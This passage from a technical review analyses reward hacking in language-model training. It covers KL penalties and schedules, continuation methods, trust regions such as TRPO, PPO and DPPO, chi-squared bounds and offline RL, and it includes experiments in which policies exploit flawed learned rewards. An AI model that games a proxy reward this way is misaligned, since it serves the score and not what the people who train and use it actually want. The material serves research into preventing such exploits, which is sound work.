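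Training can't reinforce a response that was never sampled. Shu and colleagues calculate the resulting shortfall exactly for training on a fixed set of samples from the reference policy. If the tilted policy gives total probability q to the responses in the sample, the best policy restricted to those responses falls short of the optimum by β·log(1/q). More passes over the same data can't remove this shortfall.

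That theory treats the reward as correct, so missing a response can only hurt, but it may help when the reward is a flawed proxy. At β = 1/3, missing the exploit lowers the penalized objective by about 0.26, but the restricted policy gives the good answer 90% of the time and has a true reward of 0.90 instead of −0.69. A sample of 256 responses from the reference has a 77% chance of missing the exploit.

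Drawing fresh samples from the current policy makes rare responses easier to find. Shu and colleagues recommend this when correct answers are rare. In their single-run experiments with Qwen language models, fresh samples brought further gains after training on one fixed set had levelled off. Their rewards came from programs that check answers, but with a learned reward, the same procedure also finds exploits. In the three-answer example, a batch of 64 samples contains the exploit about 6% of the time under the reference, 57% of the time under the policy for β = 1, and almost always under the policy for β = 1/2.

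If developers refit the reward model between rounds, resetting the reference policy and keeping it fixed no longer lead to the same final policy. Suppose a developer runs one round at β = 1, which raises the exploit's frequency from one to about 13 responses per thousand, and then collects new comparisons. Annotators are now more likely to see the exploit. If the refitted model scores it correctly at −2, two more rounds with resets end at a true reward of 0.90.

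The outcome is worse if the reward is corrected only after three rounds. One further round with the correct reward leaves the exploit in 6% of answers, because the resets have built the earlier errors into the reference. Training towards the original reference at β = 1/4 with the corrected reward would remove the exploit almost entirely, because the new reward model would replace the old one instead of adding its effect to those of earlier rounds.

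The equivalence can also fail with a fixed reward model. Ackermann and colleagues observed this and attribute it to the way resets change optimization dynamics.

### Continuation methods

Continuation methods deal with those dynamics. Researchers developed them for functions with many local optima, which are points that no small step improves even though a better point exists elsewhere. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) describes the general construction. It uses a family of cost functions C_λ, where C₀ is easy to minimize and C₁ is the function of interest. The method first minimizes C₀, then raises λ in small steps, each time moving from the previous solution to the nearest minimum. C₀ is typically a heavily smoothed version of C₁, in which the large valleys remain and the small ones disappear.

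Chemists have used the approach to find the shapes of molecules, and computer-vision researchers took it up in the 1980s. Bengio and colleagues stress that it isn't generally guaranteed to find the global optimum. The path may lead into a valley that is wide but not the deepest.

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, prove such a guarantee for a restricted class of functions. They smooth a function f by averaging it over a ball of radius δ around each point:

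$$\hat f_\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[f(x+\delta u)\big]$$

where u is a random point in the unit ball. The algorithm never computes this average. It takes the gradient of f at randomly shifted points, which gives the right gradient on average.

Their guarantee needs two conditions at every scale δ:

- When δ halves, the minimum of the smoothed function moves by at most δ/2.
- Within a distance 3δ of its minimum, the smoothed function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl with at least some minimum steepness σ.

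The algorithm starts with δ equal to half the width of the search region, finds the minimum approximately, halves δ and repeats. The two conditions ensure that each solution lies inside the bowl for the next stage. The search error is at most δ/4 and the minimum moves by at most δ/2, so the next search starts within 1.5 times the new radius of the new minimum. With high probability, the algorithm gets within ε of the global minimum after a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/(σ²ε²).

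Hazan and colleagues also tried the method on a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. Ordinary training often stalled in narrow valleys. Heavy smoothing removed the valleys and allowed fast progress, but used alone it ended at a higher error than light smoothing. Starting with heavy smoothing and then reducing it gave a much better solution than ordinary training. Hazan and colleagues leave open whether their two conditions are necessary, and nobody has shown that the objective in language-model training satisfies them.

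Curricula are another example. Bengio and colleagues define a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that starts with easy examples and adds harder ones until it reaches the target distribution. In one experiment, a network learning to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. The best schedule they tried spent the first 128 of at most 256 passes on the easy shapes.

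The curriculum networks had seen more distinct examples overall, so Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets mixed together. It still did significantly worse than the curriculum networks. This is good evidence that the order of training can change where a network ends up, not only how quickly it gets there. But the labels were correct throughout, so the final training objective was the task of interest. A curriculum may behave differently when the reward has a loophole. For example, Deng and colleagues found that an easy-first order can make reward hacking start earlier.

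### Randomness as smoothing

Reinforcement learning already contains a kind of smoothing, because policies choose actions at random. *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation* (Bolland, Louppe and Ernst, 2023) considers a deterministic policy for continuous actions, such as how hard to push a car, with Gaussian noise added to each action. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the noisy policy's average return equals a smoothed version of the deterministic policy's return. Training the noisy policy while reducing the noise is then a continuation method for the deterministic one.

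Bolland and colleagues give the example of a car that must reach the lowest point of a valley, and whose controller has one adjustable number. When the controller is deterministic, its return has a local maximum where a search can get stuck. With enough noise, only one maximum remains, and the search follows it to the best controller if the noise decreases on a suitable schedule. They conclude that developers should choose the amount of noise to avoid local optima, even if another amount would give a higher return at that moment.

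The proof covers policies whose average action is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, with noise that doesn't depend on those parameters. It also covers a decreasing entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour to keep the noise from shrinking too soon. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) make the related argument in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* that exploration bonuses can remove local optima while preserving the global one.

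A falling KL coefficient only partly resembles this. It fits the general construction because it gives a family of objectives that starts near imitation and ends near the bare proxy reward. But a KL penalty pulls the policy towards a particular reference, which may itself be quite predictable. A large β then leaves little randomness to smooth the objective, so the guarantees for smoothing don't automatically carry over to KL schedules.

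### What annealing the penalty achieves

Theorists have also studied falling penalties directly, usually under the name entropy annealing. Sethi and colleagues analyse problems in which a controller steers a randomly moving system until it leaves a region. They split the remaining error into optimization error, the distance from the best penalized policy, and regularization bias, the difference the penalty itself makes. A heavy penalty speeds up optimization but leaves a large bias. Lowering the penalty over time reduces both kinds of error.

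With a finite set of actions and a penalty weight of 1/(s+1) at time s, the error after time S shrinks in proportion to 1/S. With continuous actions and a weight of 1/√(s+1), it shrinks roughly as 1/√S, under further conditions. But a constant weight does at least as well in the theorems if the developer knows the length of the run in advance and chooses the weight accordingly. The error then shrinks as 1/S for finite actions and nearly as fast for continuous ones. On these bounds, the advantage of annealing the weight is that the developer doesn't have to fix the length of the run beforehand.

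*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an entropy bonus generally does not make the objective concave or free of suboptimal local maxima unless its weight is unreasonably large. The early stages of an annealing schedule may therefore not be easy to optimize. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a scheme that gradually reduces the bonus to zero approaches a particular optimal policy, but it gives no convergence rate, so a developer can't use it to choose the schedule's steps.

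All these results treat the bare reward as the goal and the penalty as a source of bias. With a flawed proxy, that bias protects the true reward. In the three-answer example, the policy at β = 1 is badly biased by the standards of annealing theory, because its proxy reward is 0.57 and the maximum is 3. But its true reward is 0.50, while the unbiased policy always chooses the exploit and has a true reward of −2.

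### A better optimum of a flawed reward

A continuation method helps find a better optimum of the final objective. When that objective is a learned reward with errors, the better optimum may be a more severe exploit of those errors. If the learned reward satisfied the conditions of Hazan and colleagues, and its highest point were an exploit, their algorithm would be guaranteed to find something that scores nearly as well as that exploit.

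A gradual path could still help by failing to find the global optimum. Suppose the proxy has a broad hill of height 1, where answers are good, and a distant spike of height 3 and width 0.02. Averaging over a window one unit wide reduces the spike's contribution to at most 0.06, so the search climbs the hill. By the time the window is narrow enough to reveal the spike, the search is too far away for the spike to affect it. This landscape breaks the first of Hazan and colleagues' conditions, because the smoothed optimum has to jump from the hill to the spike. Missing the spike would be a failure in ordinary optimization, but here the designers want the search to stay on the hill.

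*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* reports that this effect can also hurt training. In some control problems, such as flying a quadrotor, the best policy sits on a narrow spike in reward. The policy's randomness smooths the spike away, so policy-gradient training works poorly. Training can therefore miss narrow optima in practice, whether they are good solutions or exploits.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often narrow. Suppose the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses. If the proxy then gives two very similar responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error:

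$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2\,\big[\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big]^2\,P$$

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. P is the probability that two responses from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward, and L is an upper bound on how fast the true reward can change with distance. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.02. A policy on a flat part of the proxy produces few nearby pairs with such different proxy rewards, so it avoids this source of error.

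The argument assumes continuous actions and Gaussian noise, but language models choose from a discrete set of tokens. It also covers only sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a preference for flat regions could lead training to a flat maximum where the proxy is wrong, although they did not observe this. Some known errors do look broad. If a reward model generally prefers longer answers, a long answer's neighbours also score well, so smoothing would not remove that preference. A strange string of symbols that confuses a judge is more likely to be a narrow spike.

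Local optima also can't fully explain reward hacking. The penalized objective for a single prompt equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π\*), so it has only one peak as a function of the probabilities. The small problems that Karwowski and colleagues studied also have no misleading local optima in the space of occupancy measures, and their algorithm solved each one almost exactly. In some of them, true reward still fell under high pressure. A continuation method could not have prevented those falls by optimizing the proxy better.

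The analogy is also weak because language-model training already has a good starting point. Continuation methods help largely by replacing an arbitrary starting point with a good one, but even a run with a constant low β starts from the reference policy, which is the solution to the easy problem of imitation. Raising the pressure gradually adds the problems in between. These can change the outcome by keeping the policy near a good local solution only if an abrupt start would move the policy so far away that training no longer leads back to that solution. Whether it would depends on how far each update can move the policy, which β doesn't directly limit.

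## What do trust regions guarantee when the reward is wrong?

A trust region limits how far each update can move the policy. If the steps are small enough, each one provably raises the reward that training optimizes. When that reward is a flawed proxy, the guarantee covers only the proxy, and the true reward can fall at every step. Staying near the reference policy limits the harm from errors in the reward, but the usual bound on that harm is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches about 2 nats, and many language-model runs go well beyond that.

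### Conservative policy iteration

Trust regions address a problem in tasks with many steps. In each situation, or state, the policy takes an action that affects which states come next. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average choice in that state. A developer can estimate advantages from the current policy's experience and switch to a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated advantage. But the new policy reaches different states, where the estimates may be poor, so the switch can make performance worse.

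Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed mixing only a little of the new policy π′ into the old policy π:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi'$$

They prove that for any α between 0 and 1,

$$\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{new}})-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

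Here η is the policy's average reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. 𝔸 is the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of π′'s average advantage in any single state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the possible loss in proportion to α², so a small enough step always raises η if 𝔸 is positive. When rewards lie between 0 and R, choosing α = (1−γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the developer would mix in 0.25% of the new policy for a guaranteed gain of at least 0.00125.

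A later paper, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows that choosing each step to maximize the immediate gain takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², where ε is now the desired accuracy. Steps that shrink roughly as 1/k, where k counts the updates, reduce that number to one proportional to 1/ε. This schedule takes its largest steps first, the opposite of a gentle start, and is designed only to reach a good value of the given reward sooner.

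### Trust region policy optimization

Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any policy that chooses actions at random. Their method, TRPO, maximizes a surrogate objective, which stands in for the true average reward because a developer can estimate it from the old policy's experience:

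$$L(\pi)=\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})+\sum_s \rho_{\mathrm{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\mathrm{old}}(s,a)$$

A_old is the advantage under the old policy, and ρ_old(s) is how often that policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less. The surrogate accounts for the new policy's different actions but ignores the different states they lead to. Its error therefore comes from cases where the two policies disagree at least twice in one episode, which is why the error shrinks with the square of the probability of disagreeing. The resulting bound is

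$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is now the largest advantage of any action. If each update maximizes the right-hand side, η never falls. The proof assumes exact advantages.

The constant C is too large for practical use. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99 it is 39,600, so a step of 0.01 nats incurs a penalty of 396, although no policy could change the total reward by more than 100. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit on the average KL per update, which they set at 0.01 in their robot simulations. TRPO learned to make the simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty did not learn to make them hop or walk forward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that limiting the average KL also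 gives a weaker guarantee, a bound on how much performance a single update can lose.

Both proofs hold for any reward function. If a developer supplies a learned reward, η is the average proxy reward, and the theorem guarantees that this average rises. In the earlier example with three answers, lowering β from 1 to 1/3 raised the average proxy reward but lowered the true reward from 0.50 to −0.69. If a whole response counts as one action, there are no later states, so the surrogate equals the average proxy reward exactly. The trust region then has no surrogate error to correct, although the error in the reward remains.

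### Speed and distance

A trust region limits how far the policy can move in each update, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference policy. Many small updates can quickly take the policy far from the reference. Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of responses, each response counts as one action, and each update may move the policy by 0.01 nats. An algorithm that used each update's full limit to increase the exploit's share would raise it to about 1.4% after one update, 7% after three and over 50% after eleven. The policy would then be about 3 nats from the reference, although the individual updates sum to only 0.11 nats.

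KL grows with the square of the distance for small changes, so steps in the same direction produce far more total KL than steps in unrelated directions. Take a controller that picks a steering angle from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. A step of 0.01 nats shifts the average angle by 0.14 standard deviations. After 500 steps in the same direction, the number of updates in TRPO's Atari experiments, the average has shifted by 71 standard deviations and the KL from the start is 2,500 nats. The same number of steps in unrelated directions would reach only about 5 nats. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which suggests that reward training moves fairly consistently in one direction.

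Resetting the reference policy periodically falls between anchoring to the previous policy and anchoring to the initial one. If a developer reset the reference after every update, the KL penalty would penalize only step size and would no longer limit the total distance from the initial policy. Resetting it every 200 steps limits the distance between resets but not over the whole run.

A trust region also weakens one argument for a rising schedule. The previous section left open whether a low β at the start would throw the policy out of a good region. A step limit prevents such a jump even when β is low throughout, so a developer who worries only about abrupt moves doesn't need to schedule β. The step limit may also change which policies training passes through. Gao and colleagues remark that the implicit penalty in PPO, TRPO's simpler successor, seemed to cause less overoptimization than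 an explicit KL penalty.

### What closeness to the reference buys

To see what a distance limit guarantees, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error e(y) between 0 and M. The gain in true reward is then the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in the average error. That rise has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\;\le\;M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;M\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

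The total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other. The first inequality holds because, at worst, all of that probability moves from responses with no error to responses with error M. The second is Pinsker's inequality. Researchers in robot control use similar bounds when the error is in a learned estimate of future reward.

If the reward's error lies between 0 and M, a KL of 0.02 nats lets the average error rise by at most 0.1M. At 2 nats the bound is M, which is uninformative because the error can never rise by more than that. A sharper inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), lowers the bound at 2 nats only to 0.93M. Best-of-n sampling with a thousand samples already has a KL of about 6 nats, and reinforcement learning often goes further. So for most language-model runs, a KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward only to the extent that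 the errors are milder than the worst case. A limit on the KL of each update guarantees even less. At 0.01 nats per update, the average error can rise by up to 0.07M each time, so after fifteen updates the total bound exceeds M.

Even very close to the reference, the bound often fails to guarantee any improvement. If proxy scores under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in proxy reward at a given KL is σ√(2·KL). This exceeds the bound on the rise in error only if M is less than 2σ. The condition is the same at every KL, because staying closer to the reference shrinks the largest possible gain and the bound on the rise in error by the same factor. If the errors are unbounded, as in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case, there is no finite M and the bound does not apply.

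### Chi-squared divergence

A different measure of distance gives stronger protection. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If an exploit goes from one in a million responses to half of them, it adds about 6.6 nats to the KL divergence and about 250,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

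By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error among the reference's responses. This bound no longer depends on the worst error M, which a developer has no way to measure across all possible responses. The developer can estimate the standard deviation by having people label a sample of reference responses. Chi-squared divergence is also large for policies that exploit heavy-tailed errors while staying within a KL limit. In the earlier example, as the exploit becomes more extreme, the KL falls from 0.08 to 0.002 nats while the chi-squared divergence rises from 100 to 10,000.

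Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply this to direct preference methods in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They ask whether overoptimization happens because a fixed set of comparisons contains too little information or because algorithms use that information badly. Their analysis relies on a policy's coverage coefficient, 1 + χ², which measures how poorly the reference's responses cover the policy's responses. In the three-answer example, the coefficient is 3.3 for a policy that always gives the good answer and 1,000 for one that always gives the exploit.

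Algorithms that don't allow for uncertainty in the reward generally need enough comparisons to cover the worst policy they might choose, the one with a coefficient of 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that their method, χPO, needs only enough to cover the policy it is competing with. For any such comparison policy π\*, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{n}}$$

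where n is the number of comparisons, and the remaining factors depend on the range of rewards and the set of policies under consideration.

χPO changes one line of DPO. *SquareχPO* (2025), a later variant for private or corrupted data, describes the change as adding a linear term to DPO's reward. The reward goes from β·log ρ to β(ρ + log ρ), where ρ is the probability ratio. At β = 0.1, making a response 500,000 times more likely corresponds to a reward of 1.3 points under DPO and about 50,000 under χPO, so with χPO the comparisons would have to support that response overwhelmingly before the policy moved that far.

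The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that the true reward is bounded, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that reward. Like Zhu and colleagues' analysis, it therefore covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not annotators' consistent mistakes. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an imitation loss to DPO's objective does not give the same guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is not the case for language models.

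### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a weaker assumption about where the error comes from. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 over the behaviour of a base policy, which plays the part of the reference. Their term "reward hacking" means that optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

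$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and both standard deviations are calculated over its behaviour. The chi-squared divergence compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the action frequencies in Karwowski and colleagues' geometric account. If a language model's whole response counts as one action, this is the ordinary chi-squared divergence between the two policies' response distributions.

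The proof splits the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The square root limits how much of the proxy's gain can come from the uncorrelated part. Suppose r = 0.9 and χ² = 0.25. If the proxy has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If the proxy has risen by only 0.2, the bound allows a small loss in true reward.

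This guarantee remains useful at larger KL than the one from Pinsker's inequality, but it also eventually stops being useful. A policy at a given KL has a chi-squared divergence of at least e^KL − 1, and this bound determines the smallest proxy gain that could guarantee any improvement. The last column of the table gives that gain for r = 0.9.

| KL from reference (nats) | Largest rise in average error (Pinsker) | Smallest possible χ² | Proxy gain needed (standard deviations) |
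|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1M | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5M | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | M | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | M | 22,000 | 65 |

At a KL of 2 nats, a useful guarantee is still possible. A policy that drew evenly from the best-scoring 13.5% of reference responses would have this KL and the smallest χ² possible for it. If scores are normally distributed, its proxy reward would rise by 1.6 standard deviations, so its true reward would rise by at least 0.56. At 10 nats, no realistic proxy gain would be large enough to guarantee that true reward rises.

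The bound also implies how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the penalty's weight as σ_proxy·√(1−r²), so a less accurate proxy needs a heavier penalty. Both σ_proxy and r are defined under the base policy, so they stay constant throughout a run with a fixed reward model and reference. The theorem therefore gives no reason to lower the penalty as training proceeds, unless developers improve the reward model during the run.

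Laidlaw and colleagues optimized flawed proxies in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in language-model training. They measured reward hacking by comparing the optimized policy's true reward with the base policy's. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short total commute. Penalizing divergence between occupancy measures gave better true reward in all the environments than penalizing divergence between action probabilities. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and depended less on the exact coefficient. These results are good evidence that the choice of divergence penalty affects hacking, though the experiments kept the coefficient fixed within a run.

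### Combining the two anchors

Many language-model runs use both anchors, a limit on each update and a KL penalty towards the reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, presented at the ICLR conference, argue that the two increasingly conflict, because the policy has to stay near both its predecessor and a reference that it has left behind. They merge the two into one penalty:

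$$\beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

Here π₀ is the reference policy, π_t is the current policy, and α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between them. The two weighted penalties are equivalent to a single penalty for diverging from a blend of the two policies, proportional to π₀^α·π_t^(1−α). As π_t improves, the blend moves with it.

The method in effect raises optimization pressure over time. Suppose each round reached its optimum and rewards kept the same scale. The policy would then be the reference reweighted by exp(c·r), where c measures the pressure, and each round would change c to (1−α)c + 1/β. The value of c would start at 1/β and level off at 1/(αβ). With He and colleagues' settings of α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the pressure would start at the level of an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 and rise towards the level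 of one with a coefficient of 0.005, even though α and β stay fixed. With α = 0, it would rise without limit.

GPT-4-Turbo preferred answers from the regression-based version, DAR, to the starting model's 92% of the time, averaged over three tasks. The best competing method, GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt, reached 85%. A different model supplied the training rewards, so the result is some evidence of better true performance. In a separate experiment with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR also scored higher than GRPO on a conversation test, with answers barely longer than those of the model before this training.

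It is less clear that combining the anchors was responsible. In one comparison, PPO's win rate was 81% without the second anchor and 88% with it, but the version with two anchors also had a higher learning rate and a smaller weight on the reference (0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, compared with 0.03). The judge was also the same model that had supplied the rewards. A plot of reward against KL favours DAR too, but it measures DAR's KL partly from the moving policy, so it doesn't compare policies at equal distance from the reference.

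Most of these experiments measure answer quality and stability. The one clear sign of hacking came when He and colleagues set α to 0 and removed the reference anchor. Responses became needlessly long, and 8% never reached an end marker. An anchor on the previous policy did not prevent this, but in their setting a weight of 0.1 on the reference did.

### A trust region around the sampling policy

PPO, the usual method for language models, replaces TRPO's limit with a simpler rule based on the ratio between a sampled token's new and old probabilities. It stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this rule suits language models poorly. If an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks it, even though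 the probability has moved by only about one percentage point. PPO allows an update that lowers a common token from 99% to 80%, a change of 19 percentage points, because the ratio is 0.81. Their method, DPPO, blocks an update if it moves the policy further from the old policy and the estimated divergence is already above a limit.

DPPO also measures that divergence from the policy that generated the samples. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Many systems recompute the old probabilities in the training program and centre the trust region on them. In a test on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve some of the time, methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. DPPO also collapsed when Qi and colleagues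 centred its trust region on the recomputed probabilities.

DPPO comes with a proven improvement bound for language models. For responses of up to T tokens and rewards between −ξ and ξ, the surrogate's error is at most 2ξT(T−1)·D², where D is the largest total variation at any token. With 1,000 tokens, moving 0.1% of the probability at each token makes this limit about 2ξ, the largest possible change in reward. DPPO usually allows 15–20% per token, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments, not from this bound. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the improvement guarantee to a wide family of divergences and treats PPO and DPPO as special cases. Changing which divergence limits the distance from the previous policy does not correct errors in the reward.

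Most of DPPO's experiments measured stability and speed, using rewards from checking mathematical answers. In one run, Qi and colleagues instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a public learned reward model. By step 150, DPPO had reached a reward of 51 and GRPO 37, and by step 450 they had reached 70 and 45. But DPPO's later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, a separate test in which a language model compares answers. Qi and colleagues attribute this drop to reward hacking. They reported the checkpoint from step 150, which won 81% of comparisons after correction for length, against 77% for GRPO and 59% for the untrained model. DPPO's better trust region produced a better model only because they used a checkpoint from well before the learned reward stopped rising.

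## What happens when agents trained on fixed data are gradually released from imitation?

Gradual release from imitation can prevent an early collapse in performance, and in some experiments it also produces a much better final policy. The evidence comes mostly from simulated robots that learn first from recorded data and then, in many cases, from practice. In these experiments the reward is correct, and the flawed proxy is a learned estimate of future reward. Practice corrects that estimate as the imitation constraint loosens. A frozen reward model gets no such correction, so the results apply only partly to learned rewards.

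### How a critic comes to overrate unfamiliar actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded experience alone, which is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. Each record holds a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r, and the next state s′. The behavior policy is the policy that produced the records.

Most methods train two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

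$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Only r comes from the data. The second term is the critic's estimate for the action the current policy would take next, and that action may not appear in the data. *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Boney and colleagues, 2022) describes how the error spreads. An estimate that is too high raises the target for the state before it, then for the state before that. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate, so it favors actions whose values the critic overestimates.

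Suppose a state has ten untried actions, all truly worth zero, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. If this happens in every later state too and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the overestimates add up to about 150. An agent that could interact with its environment would try the action, receive a lower reward than it expected and reduce its estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't test its estimates this way.

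Behavior regularization limits the damage by penalizing the policy for departing from the behavior policy. The simplest version is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021. It adds behavior cloning (BC), another name for imitation, to a standard algorithm for continuous actions called TD3:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\bar Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-\alpha\,\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big]$$

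Q̄ is the critic's value divided by its average size, so the same α, usually 0.4, can work for tasks with different rewards. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, for a similar penalty, that the squared distance amounts to a KL divergence between two Gaussian policies with the same fixed spread. The imitation weight α therefore acts as the KL coefficient β, and a smaller α puts more optimization pressure on the critic's estimate. If that estimate rises linearly with slope g, the best action is g/(2α) away from the recorded one, so dividing α by five lets the policy move five times as far.

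No constant weight suits every dataset. If α is small, the overestimates still affect the policy, but if it is large, the policy's performance depends heavily on the quality of the records. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies to imitate the best, middle and worst 5% of the recorded attempts, then used each one as the reference. The trained policy always did at least about as well as its reference, but the best reference gave much better results than the worst.

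### Schedules for loosening the constraint

An early schedule came from robotics. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move objects, hammer nails, open doors and turn a pen. Their method, DAPG, starts with imitation of 25 demonstrations per task. It then adds an imitation term to each reinforcement learning update, with weight

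$$w_k=\lambda_0\,\lambda_1^{\,k}\,\max A,\qquad \lambda_0=0.1,\quad \lambda_1=0.95$$

where k counts the updates and max A is the largest advantage in the current batch. The imitation term loses half its relative weight about every 14 updates. The reasoning is that the demonstrated actions are at first at least as good as the policy's own, but would hold the policy back once it has caught up.

DAPG needed 52 updates to succeed at moving objects 90% of the time. By then, the decay had cut the imitation term to about 7% of its initial relative weight. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations needed 880 updates, even with a hand-designed reward that gave credit for partial progress. That reward also produced odd grips and policies that failed when the object's size or mass changed. Demonstrations reduced both problems, which suggests that imitation can supply information a designed reward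 lacks. But DAPG used a plain reward for completing the task, so the two runs differed in reward as well as in imitation. Rajeswaran and colleagues also did not compare the decaying weight with a constant one. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later applied the method to real robots.

Beeson and Montana (2022) tested scheduling much more directly in *Improving TD3-BC*. They trained TD3+BC for a million steps at α = 0.4, froze the critic, and trained the policy for another 250,000 steps at α = 0.08. For comparison, they also ran ordinary TD3+BC at α = 0.08 from the start. The scores below are true returns in the simulator, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. "Medium" data come from an agent at a third of expert level.

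| Robot and data | α = 0.4 throughout | α = 0.08 throughout | 0.4, then 0.08 with a frozen critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 56.6 | 14.8 | 100.1 |
| Walker, medium | 83.3 | 5.0 | 89.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 48.5 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 112.0 | 2.9 | 112.4 |
| Hopper, medium and expert mixed | 101.6 | not run | 69.3 |
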